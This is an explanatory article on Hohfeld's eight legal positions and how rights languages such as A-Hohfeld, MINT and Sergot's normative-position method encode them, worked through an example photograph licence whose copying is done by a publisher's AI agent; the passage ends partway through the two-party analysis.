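# Machine-readable rights languages and automated reasoning about Hohfeldian legal positions

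## The eight legal positions and the example used throughout

A machine-readable rights language is a formal notation for rules about who may, must or must not do something, and sometimes about who can change those rules. The notation has a fixed grammar, so a program can store the rules, compare two sets of them, or check whether an act complies. Much of the theory goes back to Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist who sorted legal relations into eight kinds.

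The existing languages serve different purposes. A-Hohfeld, which Layman Allen and Charles Saxon built on Hohfeld's scheme, and LegalRuleML, an XML format for legal rules, are among the languages for analysing what a clause changes and for whom. Owners use ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language, to publish the conditions on which others may use an asset. XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is for deciding whether a particular requester may perform a particular operation on a file at that moment, and the decision has to be made before the operation runs.

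In *Normative Positions*, the computer scientist Marek Sergot mentions two systems that would need precise rules, one that advises library users about their duties and rights and one that controls entry to a car park. He adds that a car park gatekeeper is not so different from a program guarding a computer file. A rule that gives only a yes or a no can be complete for the gatekeeper but incomplete for the library system, because a user with an overdue book needs to know what she owes, to whom, and what the library can now do about it.

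### Why "has a right" is ambiguous

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, traced part of the confusion in legal argument to words borrowed from the physical world. "Property" can mean a thing or the owner's legal relations concerning it. "Transfer" can mean handing over a watch or passing on the legal interest in it without moving the watch. The same confusion can easily arise with digital files, because one click often both sends someone a photograph and licenses it to them.

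The word "right" causes more confusion than either. The jurist John Chipman Gray had written that he had a right to eat a shrimp salad he had paid for, and Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, found two separate relations in that remark. The eater has no duty to leave the salad alone, and other people have a duty not to interfere with his eating. To show that the first relation can exist without the second, Hohfeld imagined owners who tell a guest, "Eat the salad, if you can", and add that they do not promise to keep out of his way. The guest wrongs nobody by eating the salad, but an owner who holds the dish so tightly that the guest cannot get at it does not wrong him either.

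Judges missed this difference. In *Quinn v. Leathem*, Lord Lindley inferred from a man's liberty to deal with others that everybody had a general duty not to prevent him. Hohfeld called this a non sequitur. The liberty alone does not create that duty, and whether the law should add it is a question of justice and policy.

Hohfeld reserved "right" in the strict sense for a relation in which the other party has a duty, and suggested "claim" as the better word. He called the absence of a duty a "privilege"; some later writers prefer "liberty". The full scheme has eight positions. The cases below come from Hohfeld and from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005).

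| Position | A case | Correlative (the other party's position) | Opposite (what the holder then lacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An employee can demand her wages from her employer | Duty | No-right |
| Duty | The employer must pay her | Claim | Liberty |
| Liberty | A landowner may walk onto his own land | No-right | Duty |
| No-right | His neighbour cannot demand that he stay off it | Liberty | Claim |
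| Power | A ship's captain can order a midshipman to scrub the deck | Liability | Disability |
| Liability | The midshipman acquires a duty as soon as the captain gives the order | Power | Immunity |
| Immunity | A landowner keeps his title whatever a stranger signs | Disability | Liability |
| Disability | The stranger cannot sell the land | Immunity | Power |

Correlatives are one relation seen from its two ends, so a program that stores the employer's duty has already stored the employee's claim. Opposites concern a single party, and they hide a trap. In Sergot's semi-formal notation, with "claim" and "liberty" in place of his "right" and "privilege", and with Duty(x, y, F) for "x owes y a duty that x do F":

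- Claim(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F)
- Liberty(x, y, F) ↔ ¬Duty(x, y, not-F)
- No-right(x, y, F) ↔ Liberty(y, x, not-F)

The "not" in the second line is easy to drop. A liberty to enter is the absence of a duty to stay out, so it is compatible with a duty to enter. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner has contracted with Y to go onto his own land, and therefore has both a liberty and a duty towards Y to enter. A program that recorded a liberty as the absence of any duty would report a contradiction there.

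Each position in the notation also holds between two named parties. If the owner of the salad promises Y never to eat it, he loses his liberty to eat it with respect to Y but keeps that liberty with respect to everyone else. Whether he may eat the salad can therefore be answered only in relation to a particular person.

"Liability" has a technical sense too, and a liability need not be a burden. A Virginia statute once made free white men between twenty-one and sixty "liable to serve as jurors". On Hohfeld's reading, the statute exposed these men to a duty to serve, which arose for a particular man only when the litigants and court officers used their powers to call him.

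### Positions about conduct and positions about change

Claims, duties, liberties and no-rights are first-order positions because they concern what somebody does. Powers, liabilities, immunities and disabilities are second-order positions because they concern changes to positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both orders with ownership of a computer. The owner has a first-order liberty to use the computer and a first-order claim that others leave it alone. Her second-order powers let her waive that claim for a friend, abandon it or sell it. She also has a second-order immunity, because nobody else can waive, abandon or sell the claim for her.

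*The Order of Physical Law* (Sichelman, 2025) compares two ways a stranger's situation on someone's land can change. If the stranger walks in without permission, he goes from complying with the rule to violating it, but the rule stays the same. If the owner gives permission, the rule changes. The owner's claim becomes a no-right, and the stranger's duty becomes a liberty.

Hohfeld observed that some legal relations change because of facts no human being controls, and others because of facts under human control. In the second case, the person whose control is paramount has the power to make the change. Hohfeld distinguished this power from the liberty to use it and from physical capacity, such as being able to sign a deed. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z, and the sale takes effect, but as against Y he has no liberty to make it. Sergot makes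 the same distinction using marriage, where someone can have the power to marry a couple but lack permission to do it, or any practical chance of doing it.

A principal exercises a power by appointing an agent to act for him. The appointment gives the agent powers, such as the power to sell the principal's goods or bind him to a contract, and gives the principal the matching liabilities. Hohfeld thought the word "authority" was ambiguous because lawyers used it both for the authorisation (what the principal and agent did) and for the powers and liberties that resulted.

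### Obligation, permission and "sees to it that"

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, provides a notation for first-order positions together with rules of inference. It starts from one operator, O, where O*p* reads "it is obligatory that *p*". The others follow by definition:

- *p* is permitted when its negation is not obligatory: P*p* = ¬O¬*p*
- *p* is forbidden when its negation is obligatory: O¬*p*

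The standard system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, adds that obligations never conflict (O*p* → ¬O¬*p*) and that when an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent (if O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*). It also makes every logical truth obligatory, a rule logicians keep mainly for convenience. It has no rule for deriving *p* from O*p*, because people sometimes break their duties.

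The formula O*p* mentions nobody, so logicians add an agency operator. E*ₐp* reads "*a* sees to it that *p*". Nearly all versions share two principles. If *a* sees to it that *p*, then *p* is true; and if two descriptions are logically equivalent, either can replace the other. The operator leaves out the means that *a* uses. With *p* for "the original photograph is altered" and *b* for a man called Ben, it separates statements that ordinary English runs together:

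- O¬E*_b p*: Ben must not alter the original.
- OE*_b* ¬*p*: Ben must see to it that the original stays unaltered.
- ¬OE*_b p*: Ben need not alter it.
- ¬O¬E*_b p*: Ben may alter it.

On most accounts the second is stronger than the first, since it obliges Ben to stop other people as well.

The philosopher John Horty gave an example that counts against writing "Ben ought to do it" as "it ought to be that Ben does it". A gambler has five dollars, and by gambling he could win five more or lose what he has. The best outcome is the one where he gambles and wins, so the formula makes gambling obligatory, though nobody would say on those facts that he ought to gamble. The objection is weaker for a licence that lists its permitted and forbidden acts, because no one has to rank uncertain outcomes to find the duties.

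Two other gaps do affect licences. Sergot points out that this logic cannot represent the party to whom someone owes a duty, or Hohfeld's powers. For the missing party, he finds promise in the Swedish philosopher Lars Lindahl's suggestion that *x* owes *y* a duty that F when, necessarily, if F fails then *x* has wronged *y*. Powers are harder to represent because, as Sichelman observes, standard deontic logic is first-order only, so any change in the rules has to come from outside the system. Saunders (1990), in *A Formal Anaylysis Of Hohfeldian Relations*, wanted all of Hohfeld's relations to be provable in one system and had to extend it with machinery for change.

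### The photograph licence

Ana owns a photograph archive in a digital store. She licenses it to Ben, a publisher, whose AI agent does the work. These are the terms:

1. The agent may copy photographs for one book until 31 March 2027.
2. Ben pays 10 euros before each copy.
3. Working copies are deleted within 30 days.
4. The originals may not be altered.
5. Ben may authorise one printing firm to copy the same photographs.
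6. Ana may end the licence on seven days' notice.
7. No term covers Ana's letters, which sit in the same store.

Item 7 is an omission, but a program that receives a request for a letter still has to handle the request. The word "may" in these clauses is as ambiguous as "right" was in the court reports Hohfeld studied. In clause 1 it grants a liberty, in clauses 5 and 6 it confers a power, and "may not" in clause 4 imposes a duty.

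| Clause | Ben's position | Ana's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liberty to copy, through the agent, for one book until the end date | No-right that he refrain from such copying |
| 2 | Duty not to copy without first paying 10 euros | Claim that he does not |
| 3 | Duty to delete each working copy within 30 days | Claim that he deletes it |
| 4 | Duty not to alter the originals | Claim that he does not alter them |
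| 5 | Power to give one printing firm a liberty to copy; disability as to a second firm | Liability to lose her claim against that firm; immunity as to a second |
| 6 | Liability to lose the licence seven days after notice; immunity against a faster ending | Power to end the licence by notice; disability to end it faster |
| 7 | None from the licence | None from the licence |

Although clause 1 names the agent, Ben holds the liberty. Hohfeld's relations hold between legal actors, such as the real persons, corporations and governments that Sichelman gives as examples. The cautious reading therefore treats the agent's copying as Ben's. Copying is a physical act and needs only a liberty. Authorising the printing firm changes legal positions, so to do this for Ben the agent would also need a power from him, and clause 5 does not settle whether he can delegate that power.

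Ben's liberty resembles that of the guest with the salad. If Ana takes the store offline for all of March, she breaks none of these terms. A court might imply a duty not to obstruct Ben, who has already paid for a copy, but the text contains no such duty.

The two readings of clause 2 differ when the agent copies a picture and Ben has not paid. If the clause only creates a debt, the copying was lawful and Ben owes Ana 10 euros. If payment is a condition of the liberty in clause 1, the copying was a breach, and Ana can object to the copy and also ask for the money. The word "before" suggests that payment is a condition, so the table lists it as one.

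There is also a dispute about whether Ben exercises a power by paying. On Hohfeld's definition it seems he does. One of Hohfeld's examples is a buyer on instalments who acquires title by making the last payment, whether or not the seller consents. Sichelman classes relations that depend on a condition as first-order when everyone can know the condition in advance. By that test alone, clause 5 would also be first-order, since it states in advance what follows if Ben authorises a firm. The kind of act is a better guide. Authorising someone consists of declaring that their legal position has changed, whereas a payment puts money in Ana's account regardless of its legal effect. On that ground, clause 2 is a first-order rule with a condition, and clause 5 confers a power. Someone who follows Hohfeld to the letter would encode both as powers.

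Clause 3 is in the passive and does not specify who must delete the copy. If *d* stands for "the copy is gone within 30 days", then O*d* is satisfied even if the store purges old files automatically, while OE*_b d* requires Ben to bring the deletion about. On the natural reading the duty is Ben's, since the copies are his. The duty can also outlast the liberty to copy. A working copy made on 20 March 2027 must be deleted by 19 April, nearly three weeks after copying has to stop, so a program that discarded the whole licence on 31 March would also discard this duty.

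The weaker formula, O¬E*_b p*, fits clause 4 better because nothing in the licence suggests that Ben has agreed to guard the archive against third parties.

The end date in clause 1 and the notice in clause 6 can each end Ben's liberty. The date takes effect without anyone acting, so it is a limit inside a first-order rule. The notice is an act by Ana that changes the rule after seven days, during which the agent may go on copying. No clause settles whether her notice also ends the printing firm's liberty.

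Standard deontic logic cannot describe the letters as a gap in the licence, because one of its theorems is that everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair that adds an operator read as "according to this set of rules". One can then say consistently that the licence, taken by itself, does not make copying the letters obligatory, forbidden or optional.

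Hohfeld's account of licences suggests how a lawyer would handle the gap. He treats a licence as a group of facts that creates a liberty, and he quotes a judge who called it permission for an act that would otherwise be a trespass. Without those facts the earlier position continues, so if Ben already owed Ana a duty not to copy her letters, he still owes it. A program that holds only the licence has no access to that earlier law, so it needs a default rule for gaps. A closed default forbids whatever the rules do not permit, so the agent may not copy the letters, while an open default permits whatever the rules do not forbid, so it may copy every page.

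### What an encoding must be able to state

Each item here comes from a clause that would lose part of its meaning without it.

1. Both parties to every position. For clause 1, also the agent that acts and the principal it acts for, as separate entries.
2. The act, the asset and the purpose. A second book falls outside clause 1 even if the agent copies the same pictures.
3. Periods that start in different ways: a fixed end date (clause 1), a deadline that runs from the making of each copy (clause 3), and a delay that runs from a notice (clause 6).
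4. A condition that applies afresh to every copy, with some record of which copies Ben has paid for.
5. Whether a duty forbids an act or demands a result, and who has to bring the result about (clauses 3 and 4).
6. For each power, who holds it, which act exercises it, and whose positions change in what way. Clause 5 needs a count as well, because Ben can use the power for one firm only.
7. Where a power stops. Ana's seven days protect Ben only if a same-day notice fails to end the licence at once.
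8. The default rule for gaps, kept apart from express prohibitions, so that an auditor can tell whether a program refused the letters because Ana forbade copying them or because no rule covered them.

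## Removing ambiguity from the text: Allen and Saxon's A-Hohfeld language

A-Hohfeld, short for Allen-Hohfeld, is a set of defined words for writing legal rules. Layman Allen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and Charles Saxon, of Eastern Michigan University, designed it for drafters who want to specify the logical structure of a rule and leave the rest in English. Allen had begun the formal work in *Formalizing Hohfeldian Analysis to Clarify the Multiple Senses of 'Legal Right'* (1974), which quotes Hohfeld's warning that "chameleon-hued words are a peril" to clear thought.

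### Vague words and ambiguous structure

A word can be imprecise in what it refers to. Allen and Saxon (1994), in *Controlling Inadvertent Ambiguity in the Logical Structure of Legal Drafting*, cite "seasonably" in the American Uniform Commercial Code. It can mean within a reasonable time, which might be anything from five minutes to five months. Drafters often want that latitude, either because they could not agree on a number or because it lets courts adapt the rule.

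Words such as "if", "unless", "and" and "shall" cause a different problem. Each has only a few possible meanings, but the one intended determines how the parts of the rule fit together. Allen and Saxon think that drafters mostly leave this structural ambiguity in by accident. They base this on nearly forty years of reading legal texts, but give no count.

They illustrate it with an invented by-law under which a director shall not vote for officers unless present at the meeting. "Unless" may only bar absent directors, or it may also require those present to vote. "Shall not" has four readings:

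- The director must not vote.
- He has the power to vote but must not use it.
- He lacks the power but is free to try.
- He lacks the power and must not try.

If an absent director votes anyway, the vote counts on the second reading, though he has broken a duty by casting it. On the third, the vote is void and he has done nothing wrong.

Allen and Saxon want drafters to control such ambiguity, and they accept that a drafter may decide to keep some of it.

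### The definitions

The 1994 version of A-Hohfeld has 35 definitions. They cover Hohfeld's eight positions, conditional versions of each, the deontic operators, and connecting words such as IF, MUST and MAY. Capital letters tell the reader that a word has its defined meaning. Three of the definitions, slightly shortened, show the method:

- "IF a THEN b": if a is so, b is so; if a is not so, nothing follows about b.
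- "IF a THEN b BUT OTHERWISE c": IF a THEN b, and if a is not so, c.
- "x MUST y": if x does not do y, there is a violation and the legal system will provide a remedy.

The first two are directly relevant to gaps in a licence. A plain IF doesn't specify what holds when the condition fails, while BUT OTHERWISE requires the drafter to specify it.

*Achieving Fluency in Modernized and Formalized Hohfeld* (Allen and Saxon, 1997) renamed A-Hohfeld the Legal Relations Language and tied it more closely to decisions in the legal system. In the 1994 version of DUTY, for example, a breach led straight to a remedy, but in the later version the injured party has to go to court first. *Some Examples of Using the Legal Relations Language in the Legal Domain* (Allen, 1998) prints the later language's 43 definitions in full.

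Two of the printed definitions contain slips. The 1994 text defines "forbidden" so that a violation occurs when the act is *not* done, which makes forbidding a copy the same as requiring one. The 1998 text corrects this, but its definition of DUTY awards the remedy to the person in breach. A lawyer would see what Allen meant in both places, but a program applying the definitions as printed would give wrong answers.

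### Duties, powers and conditions

Three operators do most of the work in the Legal Relations Language.

- **DUTY(s, p1, p2)**: person p2 owes person p1 a duty to see to it that state of affairs s is so. The person under the duty comes last, the reverse of the order in Duty(x, y, F).
- **POWER(D2(x, p), LR)**: person p can create the legal relation LR by doing x. D2 means "done by".
- **CONDITIONAL(c, LR)**: if condition c is fulfilled, LR comes into being.

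Standard deontic logic leaves out the person for whom an act is done. In *From the Fundamental Legal Conceptions of Hohfeld to Legal Relations*, Allen (1996) argued that a definition of duty must include this person as well as the one who does the act. He built DUTY from an obligation operator O, the relation D2 and another relation, D4, meaning "done for". DUTY(s, p1, p2) is equivalent to O(D2(D4(s, p1), p2)), or "it is obligatory that p2 bring about s for p1".

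POWER has a longer definition, which requires that the relation not exist yet and that it be "naturally possible" for p to do the act. When p does it, the legal system treats the act as an exercise of the power, the relation comes into being, and the power ends.

Allen then defines a legal relation recursively, which means that he uses simple relations to define more complex ones:

1. Every DUTY proposition is a legal relation.
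2. If LR is a legal relation, so are its negation and anything equivalent to it, and so are POWER(D2(x, p), LR) and CONDITIONAL(c, LR).
3. Nothing else is a legal relation.

Negation and equivalence produce the other first-order positions. Allen's RIGHT is a claim, and his PRIVILEGE is a liberty. The POWER and CONDITIONAL steps produce everything above that level, and a drafter can repeat them indefinitely. Clause 5 of the photograph licence shows how:

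- PRIVILEGE(copy, Ana, firm): the printing firm has a liberty, with respect to Ana, to copy.
- POWER(D2(authorise, Ben), PRIVILEGE(copy, Ana, firm)): Ben can create that liberty by authorising the firm.
- POWER(D2(appoint, Ben), POWER(D2(authorise, agent), PRIVILEGE(copy, Ana, firm))): Ben can give his AI agent the power to create it.

Clause 5 leaves open whether Ben has the last of these, but the notation can at least express it. Another layer could make Ben's power depend on Ana's consent, and another could let Ana delegate that consent. Allen's table lists the four basic deontic relations and 1,588 others, presumably counting forms with the names and acts left blank. The recursion generates infinitely many relations from this finite base.

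A power can also end a position, since ending a liberty is the same as creating the contrary duty. Clause 6 becomes POWER(D2(give notice, Ana), CONDITIONAL(seven days pass, DUTY(not copy, Ana, Ben))). The notice creates a conditional relation at once, and the duty to stop copying arises a week later.

### From a text to its readings with MINT

Expert systems for law usually build in a single reading of each rule. Allen and Saxon (1991), in *More IA needed in AI*, objected that most rules have several readings and described MULTINT, a prototype that helps users with interpretation. MINT (Multiple INTerpretation), a set of programs with the same purpose, works in five steps.

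1. A person, the system builder, splits the rule into its constituent sentences and looks for structural ambiguities.
2. The builder writes a question for each ambiguity and lists the possible answers in defined terms. An answer can carry links to supporting material such as court decisions. The builder puts all this in an input file.
3. MINT turns the file into a questionnaire. The user chooses an answer to each question, or adds one under "other" if the builder missed it.
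4. The program prints the rule in a normalised form, with each condition and result on its own line between capitalised connectives. It also prints an arrow diagram, in which the conditions lie along a line that leads to the result and a branch marks each BUT OTHERWISE.
5. In a further interview, the user answers questions about the facts of a case. The program then lists the results under the chosen reading, with reasons.

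Allen's main example is a sentence in the US Freedom of Information Act on fees for government documents. Under it, (a) documents "shall be furnished" free or at a reduced charge if (b) disclosure is in the public interest because (c) it is likely to add significantly to public understanding of the government's "operations or activities" and (d) it is not primarily in the requester's commercial interest. Allen found seven ambiguities in the sentence.

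| Ambiguous element | Answers | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of "and" | 2 | Whether (c) and (d) work together, or (d) is enough for a waiver by itself |
| "If" | 2 | Whether the rule also settles what happens when the conditions fail |
| Scope of "because" | 2 | Whether (d) is part of the reason for (b) or a separate requirement |
| Meaning of "because" | 3 | Whether (b) follows from (c) and (d) or needs its own proof |
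| Scope of "or" | 3 | Which words in (c) "activities" goes with |
| "Shall" | 4 | What the agency has to do, or can do |
| Negative of "shall" | 7 | What holds when the agency should not waive the fee |

The passive "shall be furnished" names neither the giver nor the recipient. Allen put in the agency and left the recipient out, so he wrote the answers with MUST rather than DUTY. These are his four readings of "shall":

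- The agency furnishes the documents free or at a reduced charge, as a plain statement of fact.
- The agency MUST do so.
- The agency has POWER to do so and MUST exercise it.
- The agency has POWER to do so and MAY, BUT NEED NOT, exercise it.

A requester who meets every condition is entitled to the waiver under the second and third readings but depends on the agency's goodwill under the fourth.

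Multiplying the number of answers to each question gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 7 = 2,016 combinations. Many cannot occur, because one answer can rule out another or make a later question pointless, and Allen puts the number that remain at 210. He does not show that calculation, but in 1994 Allen and Saxon had worked through a smaller one for Article 235 of the treaty that set up the European Economic Community, which covered cases where the Community needed to act and the treaty had not provided the powers. Four questions gave 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 combinations. If neither condition has an "otherwise", the question about the negative of "shall" does not arise, and only the 3 readings of "shall" remain. In each of the other 3 cases, "shall" and its negative combine in 9 sensible ways, so the total is 3 + (3 × 9) = 30.

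All 210 readings are grammatically possible, but nobody would defend some of them. Under one reading of "or", for example, the disclosure contributes to the government's activities instead of to the public's understanding of them. The figure is still a useful measure of how much readers rely on common sense, which a program lacks unless somebody supplies it.

Allen prints one of the readings in full. When all the other conditions of the section hold and disclosure passes the public-interest test, the agency has POWER to waive the fee and MUST exercise it. BUT OTHERWISE it lacks the POWER and MUST NOT act as if it had that POWER. On this reading, an official who waived a fee for a commercial requester would break a duty and the waiver would have no legal effect, whereas on another reading the waiver would stand.

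In *Larson v. CIA*, an appeal court resolved one of the seven ambiguities without discussing it. A man who had asked the CIA for documents about a defector challenged its refusal to waive the fee, and lost. The court assumed that he had to satisfy both (c) and (d). It accepted that he had no commercial interest, so it decided the case on public understanding. Allen shows how a builder can attach that passage of the opinion to the matching answer, so that later users see it before they choose.

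A short text can have thousands of readings. In *A-Hohfeld*, Allen and Saxon (1993) set out 2,560 structural interpretations of Imperial College's four-sentence library regulations of 1982, and used MINT to build an interpretation assistant for them. Seven readings per sentence would already give 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 combinations.

### Two clauses of the photograph licence

Clause 2 reads "Ben pays 10 euros before each copy", and clause 5 reads "Ben may authorise one printing firm to copy the same photographs". A builder following Allen's method could ask Ana and Ben these questions.

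| Clause | Element | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "pays" | A statement of fact; Ben MUST pay; payment is a condition of the liberty to copy; Ben has POWER to create that liberty by paying |
| 2 | No payment | Nothing more follows; BUT OTHERWISE Ben MUST NOT make the copy |
| 2 | "each" | A separate 10 euros for every copy; one payment of 10 euros that comes before all the copies |
| 5 | "may" | Ben MAY tell a firm to go ahead; he has POWER to authorise it; he has POWER and MAY BUT NEED NOT exercise it |
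| 5 | A second firm | Nothing more follows; he MUST NOT authorise it; he lacks POWER but may try; he lacks POWER and MUST NOT try; he has POWER but MUST NOT use it |
| 5 | "to copy" | Copying without further limits; copying within the limits of clauses 1 and 2 |

Clause 2 has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of answers. If "pays" only states a fact, the question about non-payment does not arise. If paying exercises a power, the answer to that question follows from Allen's definition of POWER, because the liberty cannot exist before the exercise that creates it. These two interpretations of "pays" leave 2 readings each, and the other two leave 4 each, so clause 2 has 12 readings.

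Clause 5 has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 combinations of answers. If "may" gives Ben only a liberty, he can tell a firm to copy without wronging Ana, but his words do not remove the firm's own duty to her. Only the first two answers about a second firm then make sense, and the question about "to copy" does not arise because the firm has gained nothing. That leaves 2 readings. Each of the two POWER answers allows 4 answers about a second firm and 2 about copying, which adds 16 readings, for 18 in all.

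Together the two clauses have 12 × 18 = 216 readings. This number depends on who writes the questions. For example, a builder who thought it absurd to read "pays" as a statement of fact would get 180.

The reading of clause 2 that makes payment a condition has this normalised form:

> IF Ben has paid Ana 10 euros for a copy,
> THEN Ben MAY make that copy through the agent,
> BUT OTHERWISE Ben MUST NOT make it.

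For clause 5, the most natural choice gives:

> IF Ben has not yet authorised a printing firm,
> THEN Ben has POWER to give one firm a PRIVILEGE, with respect to Ana, to copy the photographs within the limits of clauses 1 and 2, and MAY BUT NEED NOT exercise it,
> BUT OTHERWISE Ben lacks that POWER and MAY BUT NEED NOT engage in action that would exercise it if he had it.

The last line means that a letter from Ben to a second firm is void, but writing it does not wrong Ana. If she wants a remedy for the letter itself, the parties have to choose MUST NOT in that line.

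### Testing the claim that the language is complete

Allen believes the Legal Relations Language can describe every possible legal state of affairs and every change from one to another, and can represent every set of legal rules and every legal argument. He says that this cannot be proved logically but that one counter-example would refute it. Since the late 1950s he had challenged colleagues and students to find a state of affairs or a change that a fragment of the language could not express, and by 1998 nobody had found one.

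That is weak support. Allen does not report how many people tried, or how hard. The challenge also covered only the first two parts of the claim. He invites candidates that "may point to needed extensions", so a successful one could lead to a new definition, and the claim could still be made for the next version. The list had already grown by eight definitions since 1994, including DONE-BY and DONE-FOR. The system to which Saunders had to add machinery for change was a reworking of Allen's earlier one.

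Under Allen's definition, a power ends when its holder exercises it. This suits clause 5 of the photograph licence, since Ben may authorise only one firm. It suits clause 2 less well if paying is an exercise of a power, because Ben has to pay again for the next photograph. A drafter can avoid this problem by giving him a separate power for each copy, but a large archive would then need thousands of powers. Allen came close to the difficulty in his analysis of *Larson*. He wrote there that exercising a power "ordinarily" ends it, a qualification missing from his definition, and left open whether Larson could ask for the same documents twice.

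Time is harder to express in the language. In 1994 Allen and Saxon named terms for time and action as candidates for later inclusion. By the end of 1997 the language had terms for action, but none of its 43 definitions concerns time. The formula for clause 6 puts the English words "seven days pass" inside a condition. A lawyer can read that, but a program cannot use it to work out the date on which Ben must stop. Allen says that the underlying logic includes quantifiers, but the language also has no defined word for "each" or "one", so the builder has to write those answers for clauses 2 and 5 in ordinary English.

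Allen's definition of DISABILITY leaves out a case. He defines it as the lack of a POWER, which he spells out as meaning that either the relation already exists, or the person can do the act and it does not create the relation. Suppose Ben is unconscious and has not yet authorised anyone. He has no POWER, because it is not naturally possible for him to act. For the same reason he does not fit the spelled-out definition of DISABILITY, though Hohfeld treats the two as opposites, so Ben should have one or the other. Hohfeld would also have objected to denying Ben a POWER on this ground, since he kept legal power apart from physical capacity.

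None of this is the counter-example that Allen asked for, because a patient drafter can write all six clauses as formulas, and the missing case in DISABILITY needs only a small repair. But the drafter has to put whatever the language cannot analyse into s, x or c, which accept any English sentence. The claim is plausible if it means that the language can express who stands in which legal relation to whom, and what would change that relation. A program deciding whether a copy made on 2 April is lawful also needs the contents of s, x and c.

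### What MINT leaves to people

Allen calls finding the ambiguities the most difficult and important task in building a system. MINT cannot check whether the builder's list is complete, and the "other" option helps only if a user notices what the builder missed. Allen reports no test of whether a second builder, or a language model, would list the same seven questions for the Freedom of Information Act. Sergot's method reduces this dependence on the builder by generating the possible positions mechanically.

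People also have to choose among the readings, and Allen's analysis of *James Baird Co. v. Gimbel Bros.* shows how little the notation helps with that. Gimbel, a supplier, mistakenly offered linoleum to contractors at prices that were too low. Baird used the price in a bid for a public contract before Gimbel's telegram withdrawing the offer arrived, and later sued when Gimbel would not deliver. Allen found four powers that Gimbel might have exercised by sending its letter, and diagrammed what followed from each. Gimbel was free to withdraw under one of them and bound under the other three.

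The judge, Learned Hand, chose the first. Allen describes this as a policy choice between protecting contractors who rely on quoted prices and stopping them from bargaining those prices down after they win the contract. He then draws a fifth diagram, modelled on 1986 California legislation, which binds both sides once the contractor wins with a bid that names the supplier. The diagrams made this option easier to see, but Gimbel's letter did not specify which power Gimbel was exercising, and no program could have recovered that from the text. Clause 2 is ambiguous in the same way, so Ana and Ben have to decide whether copying without paying creates a debt or is a breach before anyone can encode the clause.

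## Listing every possible position: Sergot's method

A library rule that obliges a borrower to return a book on time does not settle whether her friend must also return it, may return it, or must leave it alone. A drafter who thought only about the borrower would miss this question. MINT depends on a person to notice such questions, but Sergot's method generates them by calculation. It starts from some parties and a state of affairs, such as "the book is back by the due date", and lists every combination of obligations and permissions that is consistent and complete. A combination is complete if it settles every question of the chosen form.

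Sergot calls each combination a normative position. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger began this line of work in the 1950s and 1960s, and Lindahl refined it in 1977.

### Seven positions for one party

Clause 4 of the photograph licence is a small case that can illustrate the method. Let *g* be the AI agent, whose acts count as Ben's, and let *p* again stand for "the original photograph is altered". The method has four steps.

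1. List the agent's possible acts. It either sees to it that *p* or does not, and it either sees to it that ¬*p* or does not. That makes four combinations.
2. Delete the contradictory ones. Nobody can see to it both that the original is altered and that it is unaltered, because both would then be true. Three acts remain: the agent alters the original (E*_g p*), keeps it unaltered (E*_g* ¬*p*), or does neither, which Lindahl calls being passive.
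3. Write either "permitted" (P) or "not permitted" (¬P) in front of each act. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conjunctions.
4. Delete the contradictory ones again. Only the conjunction that permits none of the three acts fails. The agent is always doing one of them, so this conjunction would forbid everything it could do, and standard deontic logic rules that out.

Seven conjunctions remain, numbered here as Lindahl numbered them.

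| | Agent alters the original | Agent keeps it unaltered | Agent does neither | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | It may do as it likes |
| 2 | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted | It may alter the original or leave it alone, but may not protect it |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Not permitted | It must settle the matter one way or the other |
| 4 | Not permitted | Permitted | Permitted | It may protect the original or leave it alone |
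| 5 | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted | It must alter the original |
| 6 | Not permitted | Not permitted | Permitted | It must stay out of the matter |
| 7 | Not permitted | Permitted | Not permitted | It must keep the original unaltered |

Logicians call these conjunctions maximal because any statement added from the same list would either be redundant or contradict the conjunction. Exactly one of the seven holds in any situation. Obligations need no separate columns, because an act is obligatory when it is the only one permitted.

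Sergot illustrates the third row with a judge, who may have a prisoner locked up or see to it that he is not, but may not leave the question undecided.

On the reading chosen earlier, clause 4 means that the agent must not alter the original (O¬E*_g p*). That excludes rows 1, 2, 3 and 5 and leaves rows 4, 6 and 7. These three differ on whether the agent may take steps to keep the originals unaltered, such as marking them all read-only before it starts work. Row 7 requires the agent to take some step of this kind, row 4 allows it, and row 6 forbids it. Row 6 might suit Ana if she edits her own files and does not want to find them locked. The clause does not specify which row applies.

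### Two parties and 255 positions

With a second party the number of positions depends on how finely the analysis separates acts.

| Analysis | What the method combines | Consistent positions |
|---|---|---|
| Kanger | 6 positions for each party, so 36 pairs | 26 |
| Lindahl, one party at a time | 7 positions for each party, so 49 pairs | 35 |
| Lindahl, both parties together | 7 joint acts | 127 |
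| Sergot | 8 joint acts, with passivity split in two | 255 |

Kanger had only six positions for one party because he did not ask whether the party may remain passive. His scheme therefore puts the judge in the same class as someone who may do as he likes. Ten of his 36 pairs of positions are contradictory, as when one party must alter the photograph and the other must keep it unaltered. Fourteen of Lindahl's 49 pairs are also contradictory.

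Pairs of separate positions can state that Ana may act and that the agent may act, but not whether both may act at once. Nor can they express a duty that falls on two parties without falling on either individually. Clause 3 of the licence, "working copies are deleted within 30 days", could be such a duty. If *d* means that the copy is deleted in time, O(E*_a d* ∨ E*_g d*) requires Ana or the agent to delete it but leaves open which. Lindahl covered these cases by listing joint acts. Each party has three acts, which makes nine joint acts, but two are impossible because one party would be altering the photograph while the other kept it unaltered. Each of the remaining seven is either permitted or not, and at least one must be permitted, so there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions.

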